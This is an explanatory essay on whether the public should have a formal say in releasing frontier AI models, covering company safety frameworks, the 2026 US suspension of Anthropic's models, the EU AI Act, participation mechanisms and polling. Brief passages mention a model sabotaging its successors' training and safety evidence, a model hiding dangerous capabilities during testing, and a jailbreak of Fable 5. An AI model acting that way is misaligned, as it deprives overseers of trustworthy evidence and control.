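# Should the public have a formal say in the release of frontier AI models?

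## Who decides on a release, and what a formal public role would be

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a small number of companies build them. The release decision covers whether, when, to whom and in what form a company makes a model available. At the end of 2026, company executives make this decision, and authorities in the United States and the European Union can delay, restrict or reverse it. Members of the public can answer surveys, send feedback and vote for the politicians who oversee the regulators, but they have no formal role. A formal role is a part in the decision that a rule fixes in advance, such as a right to be consulted or a binding vote.

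A formal public role could take many forms, from opinion polls to citizens' assemblies and referendums. Researchers have tried several of these on AI, but mostly to ask how models should behave or how fast the technology should advance. Very little of that work asked people about the release of a particular model.

### What a release decision consists of

AI models are usually released in steps. A company first uses a new model internally, and the risks begin there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, predicts that the danger of sabotage by an AI system will arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes some internal use, as well as outside deployment, conditional on a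 finding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

With staged access, selected customers or organisations get the model before, or instead of, everyone else. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, and Anthropic sells a widely available model, Fable 5, alongside a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. With general availability, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on servers the company controls.

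Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone who has them run, copy and alter the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. A company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. A public role that takes effect only after release would therefore not work for open weights, even if it worked well for hosted models.

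How a model is released matters about as much as when. Fable 5 launched with filters against misuse in cybersecurity and a rule that Anthropic would keep customer data for 30 days to detect attacks. When the model returned after its withdrawal, it had new safeguards, and an older model handled the requests they blocked. Release decisions are therefore rarely a simple yes or no, which is awkward for any mechanism that can only approve or reject a release.

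### Who decides at the end of 2026

Frontier AI companies make release decisions under written safety frameworks. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

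The judgement depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's definition of the harms includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company sorts capabilities into tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with a more tentative tier for manipulation. It uses test results in making what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also takes feedback from academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies and government agencies when it considers this appropriate.

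Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, with some redactions, in which it says whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. It aims to have independent outsiders review these reports. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, can request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

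Technical evidence can narrow the range of answers about benefits and risks, but someone still has to decide how much risk to other people a given benefit is worth. For now the company decides, and it can change the terms on which it decides. Anthropic once promised to pause development if the capability of its models far outran safety research, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped that promise. Anthropic reasoned that the world might end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on. That may well be right, but a voluntary framework still binds a company only for as long as the company agrees with it.

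The US federal government entered the process on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. General release may come much later than the release to partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a covered model, and the models' cyber capabilities are measured through a classified process. Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

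Ten days later the government used a much blunter instrument, export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has long used them for such things as encryption software and semiconductors, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, but considered this one narrow and its results available from other companies' models.

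Anthropic's models came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but released only a limited preview at the government's request. The broad launch was approved in early July.

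The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* draws the obvious conclusion from this sequence: a framework is voluntary in name only when companies have just watched the government switch off a competitor's product. The think tank is a committed opponent of the administration, and its warnings about political favouritism describe what could happen, not what has. The events themselves are in the companies' own announcements, though, and the article concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint concerns secrecy. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on October 13, with outsiders unable to tell which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the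 two are one voice.)

The European Union relies on a statute, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has given the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before release. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice describes one way to do so. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary for that code. Compared with the American arrangement, the European one has published rules and a named authority, and it leaves the initial release decision to the company.

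### Where the public enters

Companies do ask the public for its views. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and found that 64% feared job losses. OpenAI collects public comments on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback led to many changes to the text, and that a broad set of people inside the company approves the final version. The survey was about AI in general and the comments are about model behaviour, so neither gives the public a say in whether a particular model is released.

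The public's other route to control is through elections. American voters chose the president who signed the June order, and European voters elect the parliament that helped write the AI Act. This is real public control, and defenders of ordinary representative government may think it enough. In the United States it is weak for now because, as the Center for American Progress stresses, the executive acted without explicit authority from Congress and under a framework that voters cannot read.

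The main participants' proposals to fix the process would make release decisions more accountable, but officials, judges and legislators would still make them. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and the possibility of a congressional override.

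### Six ways of asking the public

A mechanism for giving the public a say in releases has to specify who takes part and what they know when they give their views. Six such mechanisms come up often in the debate.

- A poll puts fixed questions to a sample of a population without preparing them. It measures public sentiment, what people say they want when someone simply asks.
- An informed survey gives respondents balanced information first, usually a text or a video, and then asks. They do not discuss it with one another.
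- A deliberative poll surveys a random sample twice, before and after the participants have read briefing material and talked it over in small groups. The result is a set of individual answers, and the change between the two rounds is often the finding of interest.
- A citizens' assembly brings together a group chosen by lot to resemble the population. Over several days or weekends its members hear evidence, argue, and write joint recommendations.
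- In an open consultation an authority publishes a question or a draft and anyone may reply. The respondents select themselves, so the replies can be rich in argument and tell little about how many people agree.
- A referendum puts a set question to the whole electorate. The law behind it determines whether the result binds or only advises.

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics, groups chosen by lot that learn and discuss before they report. Both are used to find out considered opinion, which is what people want once they have had information and time. Considered opinion can differ from public sentiment on the same question, and much of the disagreement over public participation is about which of the two should count.

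### How much power: the Democracy Levels

Each of these mechanisms can have more or less power. A government can ignore an advisory referendum, and a company could in principle promise to obey an assembly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a scale for this power called the Democracy Levels. It is modeled on the scale of autonomy for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. In the Democracy Levels, control passes from a "unilateral authority", which may be a company or a regulator, to a democratic process. The paper borrows a loose definition of a democratic process as one that involves some kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage.

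The public's formal role can grow in five steps: informing a decision, specifying it, making it binding, initiating the process automatically, and governing the process. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate these roles with rules on persuasion by AI systems, but the definitions also apply to a release. Suppose a company has built a model that finds software flaws far better than its predecessor. Fifty partner organisations already use it, and the company must decide whether to make it generally available.

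At Level 0, the leadership decides alone. It may listen to its safety staff and outside experts, but it has no obligation to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic currently operate at this level, according to their frameworks. If a government agency is treated as the authority, an order it issues without consulting anyone is also Level 0.

At Level 1, the company voluntarily convenes a mini-public and writes the question itself. The members recommend delaying the release until hospitals and water utilities have fixed the flaws that the model found. The company's leaders consider the recommendation and its possible implications, but they can still release the model the next day.

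At Level 2, the members produce a decision the company could carry out as it stands, such as general availability in 60 days with no open weights and a fixed list of blocked uses. The decision takes effect by default. The company's leadership can amend or veto it only by a procedure or on criteria that the leadership set in advance. A new security finding might be sufficient grounds, but frustration with the delay would not be.

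At Level 3, the company has no veto and must do what the mini-public decided within its remit, unless that proves infeasible for technical or legal reasons. For example, an export-control directive like the one of June 12 would override a public decision to release the model. A decision to hold it back would seldom conflict with any law.

Below Level 4, the company chooses whether to ask the public. At Level 4, it commits in advance to putting any model that scores above a stated threshold on tests of cyber capability through a binding process before general availability, so it could not skip the process for a model it was in a hurry to sell.

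At Level 5, democratic bodies also control the process itself. They decide which models trigger it, how members are chosen and what happens when two bodies disagree, through a system of checks and balances. The company keeps no reserve power over release, at least within the domain it has handed over.

Ovadya and colleagues note that one organisation can sit at different levels for different decisions. For example, the release of a new model might be at Level 2 while the rules for its behaviour are at Level 4. They do not argue for this arrangement, but it is plausible. Rules for behaviour can be written without a deadline and revised later. A release has a date, depends on test results that may be confidential, and can run into problems that emerge the week before. These are reasons for the organisation to keep a veto over releases. The considerations they list for choosing a level include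 the importance of speed, the value of legitimacy and the feasibility of handing over power.

The paper also names a decision that lies between the two: which safety thresholds increasingly capable models must meet before release. This decision fits the paper's criteria for a stronger moral case for handing over power, because it affects third parties who cannot easily opt out, and its effects are large enough to justify the process. If the public set these thresholds, it would shape every later release without having to assemble for each one.

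The scale leaves out an arrangement that matters for release, the duty to consult. Under this duty, one of the most common forms of public participation, an authority must ask the public every time but may disregard the answer. The scale includes automatic initiation only at Level 4, where the public also has binding power, so a duty to consult combines the automatic initiation of Level 4 with the weak output of Level 1. It would be a formal role because a rule would establish it in advance. A one-off assembly held at the company's discretion would not be a formal role, even though it would give the public the same power over the outcome.

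### Being heard, being binding, and which public

"Giving the public a say" raises at least three questions: whether anyone asks the public, whether the public's answer constrains the decision, and who counts as the public. People who agree on one of these often disagree on another.

The Democracy Levels are designed to separate the first two. They also show why the choice of mechanism limits how much power it can have. From Level 2 upwards, the authority must be able to implement the mechanism's output directly. A poll in which most respondents want AI to slow down does not meet that test, because a company cannot tell from it what to do with a particular model. Ten thousand consultation replies do not meet it either, because someone must first summarise them. Polls and open consultations therefore tend to stay at Level 1, unless the question is the decision itself. Assemblies can go higher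 because their members write their own text, and referendums can because the ballot question can be the text.

Giving the public more power is not always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues judge a democratic system separately on the quality of its process, the authority's ability to delegate and public trust, and warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process binds the authority to a poorly made decision. They place the Oversight Board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, at Level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which routinely bind the company, but note that the board was not designed to be democratically representative. Meta's Community Forums on AI were meant to be representative but only inform the company, which puts them at Level 1. They see Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans helped write principles for a model,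 as a step from Level 0 to Level 1.

The scale offers little help in deciding which public should have a say, because every process on it starts from a "constituent population" that somebody has already chosen. For a release, that population could be the model's users, the citizens of the country where the company is based, the residents of every market where it sells, or everyone the model could harm. These groups can differ widely. In June 2026, an American agency issued an order against access by foreigners, and customers everywhere lost the model, including Americans. A citizens' assembly of Americans would have represented only some of those people. If the company had been about to publish the weights, even more people would have been affected, since anyone in the world could have downloaded the weights and nobody could have taken them back.

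## The case for and against lay judgement

Before a company releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, someone has to find out whether it could help criminals break into a hospital's network. This is a factual question, which tests and other evidence can help to answer. Someone also has to decide whether the model's benefits justify a small chance of such a break-in, which is a value question about how much risk people should accept and for whose benefit.

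People who want the public to take part in release decisions usually see those decisions as mainly about values, while people who would leave them to specialists usually see them as mainly about facts. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on which questions in a release decision are about values and which are about facts.

### Facts and values in a release decision

Older industries make a fairly sharp distinction between estimating a risk and deciding how much risk is acceptable. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, safety engineers first estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, then compare the estimate with a limit set in advance. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death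 above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineering alone cannot determine what these limits should be, although engineers can work out whether a reactor meets them.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't specify how much harm is likely. They still involve a value judgement, but it is implicit in phrases such as "meaningful uplift". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that none expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did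 not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the 12 companies documented how it had chosen its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new documents.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, which checks whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. The method requires someone other than the developer to set that limit first, through public deliberation. The limit cannot be derived from the system's behaviour or training data.

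Suppose testers estimate that a release would raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. That is an average of 0.2 extra deaths a year, and a model useful in medicine could easily save more lives than that. But the deaths would come all at once, and many of the victims would never have used the model. Whether the risk should therefore count for more than its average death toll is a question of values, and an expert on cyberattacks has no special authority on it.

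Having experts judge the facts and the public judge the values is only an approximation, because the two kinds of question get mixed up in practice. Testers have to decide how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous, and that depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a real danger. Similarly, people who badly misunderstand what an attack would do cannot give a useful answer about whether to accept the risk of one.

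*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that strong developer authority over release is often necessary, because a developer may notice a jump in capability, or signs of misuse in biology or cybersecurity, that its business customers could not reliably observe in time. The paper compares developers with those customers, but the point applies with more force to the general public. However, the developer's better information mainly supports a power to stop a release, and the paper itself refers to an emergency veto. That information gives much less support to a power to go ahead when others who know the same facts find the risk too high.

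### The claim of those who bear the risk

Whether to accept a serious risk is a question of values, and the legitimacy argument is that the people exposed to that risk should have a say in the decision. Customers give a sort of consent when they sign up for a model, but patients do not consent to the risk that criminals will use it to attack their hospital.

Under what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in it. *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* (Stehr, 2022) defends the principle as the right way to decide who should have a vote in a democratic corporation, while accepting that it lets in a very wide range of people. An essay in Jacobin (2026) also asks who is affected by the development of AI, but adds "how deeply". The addition matters because hardly anyone thinks a bakery should get a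 vote on whether the bakery next door cuts its prices, even though the cut would affect it.

The principle needs a limit, and a reasonable one is that the harm must be serious, hard to avoid and hard to compensate for. A model with strong cyber capabilities could meet that test, especially if the company publishes its weights, but a slightly better writing assistant would not. So the argument supports a public role in some releases, and someone still has to decide which ones qualify.

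Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when the public's preferences shape it, process legitimacy when the procedure is fair, open and accountable, and output legitimacy when the results serve people well. A company that releases a safe and useful model has some output legitimacy even if it consulted nobody. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 had some input legitimacy because it came from an elected president's administration, but the secrecy around it weakened its process legitimacy.

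Good results alone do not satisfy people who care about the first two. An essay on democratising AI at New Global Politics argues that a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding issues of public concern has great value, beyond the value of spreading AI's benefits widely. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that the value of making a model available to everyone depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect, so access is not good in itself. A company therefore cannot show that a release is democratic by pointing to how many people can use the model.

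This argument depends on people having views about acceptable risk that are really theirs and would not reverse if someone worded the question differently. If rewording could reverse public opinion on releases, following that opinion would amount to following whoever wrote the question. People do not need to be wise or well informed about machine learning for the argument to hold.

### Whether elected governments already provide the say

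One objection is that democracies already decide which risks are acceptable by electing governments that regulate. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that wider participation in AI governance duplicates existing structures, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, and meets no real demand for legitimacy. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive bodies that already take decisions more democratic.

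The history of risk regulation gives this reply some support. Regulators wrote the limits for aircraft and reactors, and few people think those limits are illegitimate because no citizens' assembly voted on them. The distinction between facts and values shows that a company should not set the tolerable risk by itself, but not that citizens chosen by lot should set it when a regulator answerable to a parliament could.

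The reply is that elected governments are not doing this job for frontier models, least of all in the United States, where voters cannot read the government's framework. Elections also bundle hundreds of issues into one choice, so a vote for a president is almost no evidence of whether the voter wants a model released. Jacobin's essay opposes leaving AI to elected officials at all, arguing that state control would deepen AI's worst harms under the current administration. Landemore argues more generally in *Politics Without Politicians* that electoral politics is broken, with politicians beholden to special interests and obsessed with re-election. She wants to give power to ordinary people chosen by lottery.

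Each government's reach is also limited to some of the companies and some of the markets. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) begins its survey of possible decision-makers with the sentence "Frontier AI has no single centre of control."

Himmelreich's redundancy objection is strong wherever a legislature has set a public standard for acceptable risk and a regulator enforces it. A citizens' assembly on each release would then mostly repeat their work. Where no such standard exists, an assembly would have little to duplicate. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common sceptical arguments and conclude that democratising AI may well have drawbacks, but that people should not dismiss it too early. That seems right about the redundancy objection, because its strength depends on how well existing institutions work and could change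 with one good statute.

### What a majority can get right

Another argument holds that large groups of ordinary people make good decisions, whatever their right to make them. Its mathematical core is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that a majority is right is then

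$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}$$

With *p* = 0.6, this comes to about 0.98. Each person is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but they make different mistakes, so the majority is usually right. A group of 11 such people would be right only about 75% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, however, 101 people reach the correct answer only about 2% of the time, because the vote magnifies a shared tendency to be wrong.

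The weak point is the assumption that voters judge independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading article and are then likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence everyone has seen points to the right answer in 70% of decisions, and in those decisions each person has a 0.6 chance of being right. In the other 30%, the evidence is misleading and each person's chance falls to 0.4. For 101 people, the probability of a correct majority is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69. A million people would do hardly any better, because the probability can't exceed 0.70, the proportion of decisions in which the evidence points to the right answer. If the evidence were misleading in more than half of decisions, adding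 voters would make a correct majority less likely.

| How the voters fare | One person is right | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right with probability 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| Independent, each right with probability 0.4 | 40% | 2% |
| Evidence misleads everyone in 30% of decisions | 54% | 69% |
| Evidence misleads everyone in 60% of decisions | 48% | 40% |

The ceiling comes from a version of the theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers more plausible than Condorcet's own. The ceiling matters a great deal for release decisions because most of the evidence about an unreleased model comes from one company's tests. Stelling and colleagues warn that an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities during testing. That would mislead the company's safety team as well as a citizens' assembly. Adding jurors would not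 help much, but a second set of tests run by someone else might.

The public also has sources of error that specialists may avoid. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes two distortions in what people hear about AI: exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism. The mistakes might partly cancel out if half the public believed each, but not if everyone heard the same one in the month before a vote. Briefing material can correct such errors, but it is also a shared influence. Ter-Minassian reports that some members of France's citizens' convention on climate felt that the experts were steering them.

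The theorem supports lay decisions on the factual questions only if ordinary people are right more often than wrong about matters such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. There is no good reason to expect that of people who have not seen the tests. Even after a briefing, they would mostly be judging which experts to believe.

Value questions raise a different difficulty, because the theorem applies only where there is a correct answer. Critics such as Muirhead doubt that political questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theorem does not need eternal moral truths, only a standard that the society already shared before the vote. That may work for a question such as whether a release fits the level of risk that a country accepts elsewhere. It is harder to see what the correct trade-off would be between faster medical research and a slightly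 higher chance of disaster, if people simply weigh these things differently. The argument therefore applies most clearly to factual questions, where lay people know least.

The same arithmetic does support a more modest claim, which doesn't require the question to have a correct answer. If 60% of a population would accept a risk after learning about it, a random group of 101 will contain a majority who accept it about 98% of the time. The group then serves as a sample of what the rest of the population would think. This works only if the group is random and its discussions do not lead it to a conclusion that other groups would not reach. It is also unreliable when opinion is close. If 52% would accept the risk, a majority of the group would accept it only about two times in three.

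### Landemore's argument from diversity

Landemore argues that ordinary people can also be trusted because they think differently from one another. According to a review of her book at democracy.community, she claims that a varied group of ordinary people will solve problems better than experts who all attended the same elite universities. When searching for a solution, experts with the same training tend to get stuck in the same place, but someone who thinks differently may see a step they all missed, which lets the group continue.

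That can only happen if somebody in the group has a useful idea and the others can recognise it. Diversity of background does not guarantee either. Adding people can also lower a group's accuracy if they know much less than the existing members. Three specialists who are each right 90% of the time, independently, reach a correct majority about 97% of the time. If two people who are right 55% of the time join them and all five have an equal vote, the figure drops to 93%.

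The strength of this argument depends on the task. A randomly chosen group is unlikely to contain anyone who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus is sound. But it may well contain a nurse who knows how long her hospital takes to update its software, or a bank clerk who has watched customers fall for cloned voices. Such people could point out harms that a company's safety team had not thought of. This could help companies, since Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks committed the company to a process for finding entirely new categories of risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that engaging the people affected by a problem leads to descriptions of it that are fairer and better suited to its context.

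This is a reason to consult varied people early, while the company is still deciding what to test for. It is a weaker reason to give them the final vote, because one nurse's warning can be useful even if most of the group doesn't share it.

### Brennan's argument from competence

The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks power over other people should require competence. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. The first paid no attention to the trial, the second relied on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that none of these verdicts should stand, even if one is correct, because the jurors exposed the defendant to undue risk by deciding so badly.

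From this Brennan derives the competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. He applies the principle to elections and concludes that countries should restrict the vote to citizens with enough political competence. He concedes that this might also be unjust, but considers it less unjust than universal suffrage.

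Brennan also has an answer to the argument that those who bear the risk should have a say. He says people have a right to govern themselves, but a vote also gives them power over others. This is a problem for votes on release because nobody can accept the risk of a published model for herself alone. A majority that votes for release accepts the risk on behalf of everyone who voted against it, though a chief executive who approves a release also accepts it on behalf of others.

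The principle would count heavily against a referendum on a particular model if most voters knew little about it and had no reason to find out. It is a much weaker objection to mini-publics, because Brennan's own model of a competent decision-making body is a jury, made up of ordinary people chosen at random who hear the evidence before they decide. American courts remove jurors who show bias. An executive whose wealth depends on a company's share price would be unlikely to serve on a jury in a case about that company, however much she knew about the technology.

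The success of juries is only indirect evidence that the public could judge AI releases well, because jurors have a different task. In a criminal trial, lay people decide the facts and the law sets the standard of proof. Most arguments for a public role in releases reverse this, with specialists establishing the facts and lay people setting the standard.

The philosopher David Estlund objects more broadly to rule by the knowledgeable. According to an Econlib (2011) post on Brennan's article, he uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that expertise is enough to entitle someone to power over others. Brennan's principle avoids this fallacy because it disqualifies the incompetent without giving experts any right to rule. But Estlund also doubts that anyone can establish who is competent to the standard needed to exclude people. His doubt is plausible for frontier models,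 since an engineer may understand a model's test results perfectly and still know no better than a nurse how much risk a city should run.

Decisions about pandemic lockdowns depended on values as well as science. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but whether that was worth a year of children's education was a value question, which elected governments mostly answered. This is slightly different from Ter-Minassian's account of the lockdowns as a case in which scientific expertise had to override public opinion. An essay for Publix on democratising AI objects to companies that frame their decisions as purely technical, and the lockdowns show how such a framing can leave out important value questions.

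Involving the public could slow decisions and expose confidential or dangerous information. These objections strengthen the case for relying on specialists, but they are more about how to design the process than whether lay people are competent to judge.

### A public that lives in every country

A frontier model can affect people anywhere, so some supporters of public participation call for a worldwide process, though no process can consult everyone. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, propose a global assembly commissioned by the United Nations. The assembly would agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would write policies for particular places.

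A global assembly of 100 people, drawn in proportion to population, would have about four Americans and about 18 Indians. Most countries would have no member at all. The sampling argument still holds in principle, since a random group can resemble the world without including every nation. But it works only if people in unrepresented countries accept that strangers elsewhere would reach much the same conclusion as they would. That is plausible for a question like whether AI companies should prevent mass-casualty attacks, but much less so for a trade-off between safety and access to cheap medical advice, which might look quite different in a country with few doctors.

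A national assembly is more practical than a global one but leaves out more people. Americans might give too little weight to harms abroad, or vote to withhold a model that people elsewhere need more than they do. These problems are not a reason to prefer the present arrangement, in which a few executives and officials decide for eight billion people. But even a well-run American assembly could find out only which risks Americans would accept, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

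## What opinion polls show and how far they can be trusted

Pollsters repeatedly found in 2025 and 2026 that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that large majorities want someone to check the most powerful models before companies release them. The size of the majority depends on how pollsters asked. On harder questions, such as whether to ban more powerful AI, support can shift from a majority to a minority depending on which alternatives they offer.

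Respondents answer these polls without preparation, so the results measure public sentiment. Nearly all the polls cover AI in general or the rules for releasing it, not whether a company should release a particular model.

### The pace of development

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

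Other pollsters got different figures for the share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put it at 63% in February 2026, and TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports 71% in a YouGov poll for the Economist. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports only about half in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose run for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

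Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked one of the three speeds. Pew's extra option seems to have drawn people away from "about right", which fell to 19%, and "too slowly", which fell to 2%, but hardly any from "too quickly". The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who think AI is moving too fast hold that view more firmly than others hold theirs.

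CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults that month, nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI to understand its safety risks better, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The Quinnipiac figure combines people who want AI slowed with people who want it stopped, which are quite different positions.

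It is also hard to infer people's views on model releases from the answer "too fast". The Associated Press spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Holding back a new model for two months of security tests would not address that concern. Other people may be thinking of data centres or their children's homework. A company can learn something about the public mood from the finding that 64% of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, but very little about whether to release its next model.

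### Checks before release

Some polls deal more directly with the release decision. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The title of its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, suggests that the institute sympathizes with the safety side. In one question, respondents read that White House officials were considering a more formal pre-release safety review for the most advanced models, and then read an argument on each side. Supporters said that powerful AI should face checks like other products that could affect public safety. Opponents warned of red tape, slower innovation and too much official control over which products reach the public.

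The AI Policy Institute asked people, "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 65% supported it, 19% opposed it and 15% were not sure. When the institute asked people to choose between required and voluntary government review, 65% wanted it required and 22% voluntary.

The survey ended the day before the Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The respondents were therefore supporting a review they had to imagine, before they had seen the government remove a popular model from the market.

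The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while both models were still unavailable. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 80% of respondents would let federal officials stop a company from releasing an AI system "found to pose a risk", and 89% supported independent review before deployment. Respondents could support or oppose each measure, strongly or not, but had no neutral option.

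Verasight's question is about as close as any of these polls gets to a release decision, but it is worded as if someone had already decided whether the system is risky, which is the difficult part. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the weakness in Fable 5 was a serious risk at all, and someone who supports blocking risky systems could have taken either side. Almost every useful technology poses some risk, so the answer depends on how much risk the respondent had in mind.

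The same problem affects a poll by Demand Progress, a campaign group that wants more oversight of AI. In its *Instead of Listening to Americans, Ted Cruz and Big Tech*, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions differ in more than one way, but one would expect a 22-point drop when a question mentions a drawback.

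### Bans and pauses

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Respondents first read short explanations of terms such as "superhuman AI". The main result, published in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), was that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. In the same survey, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

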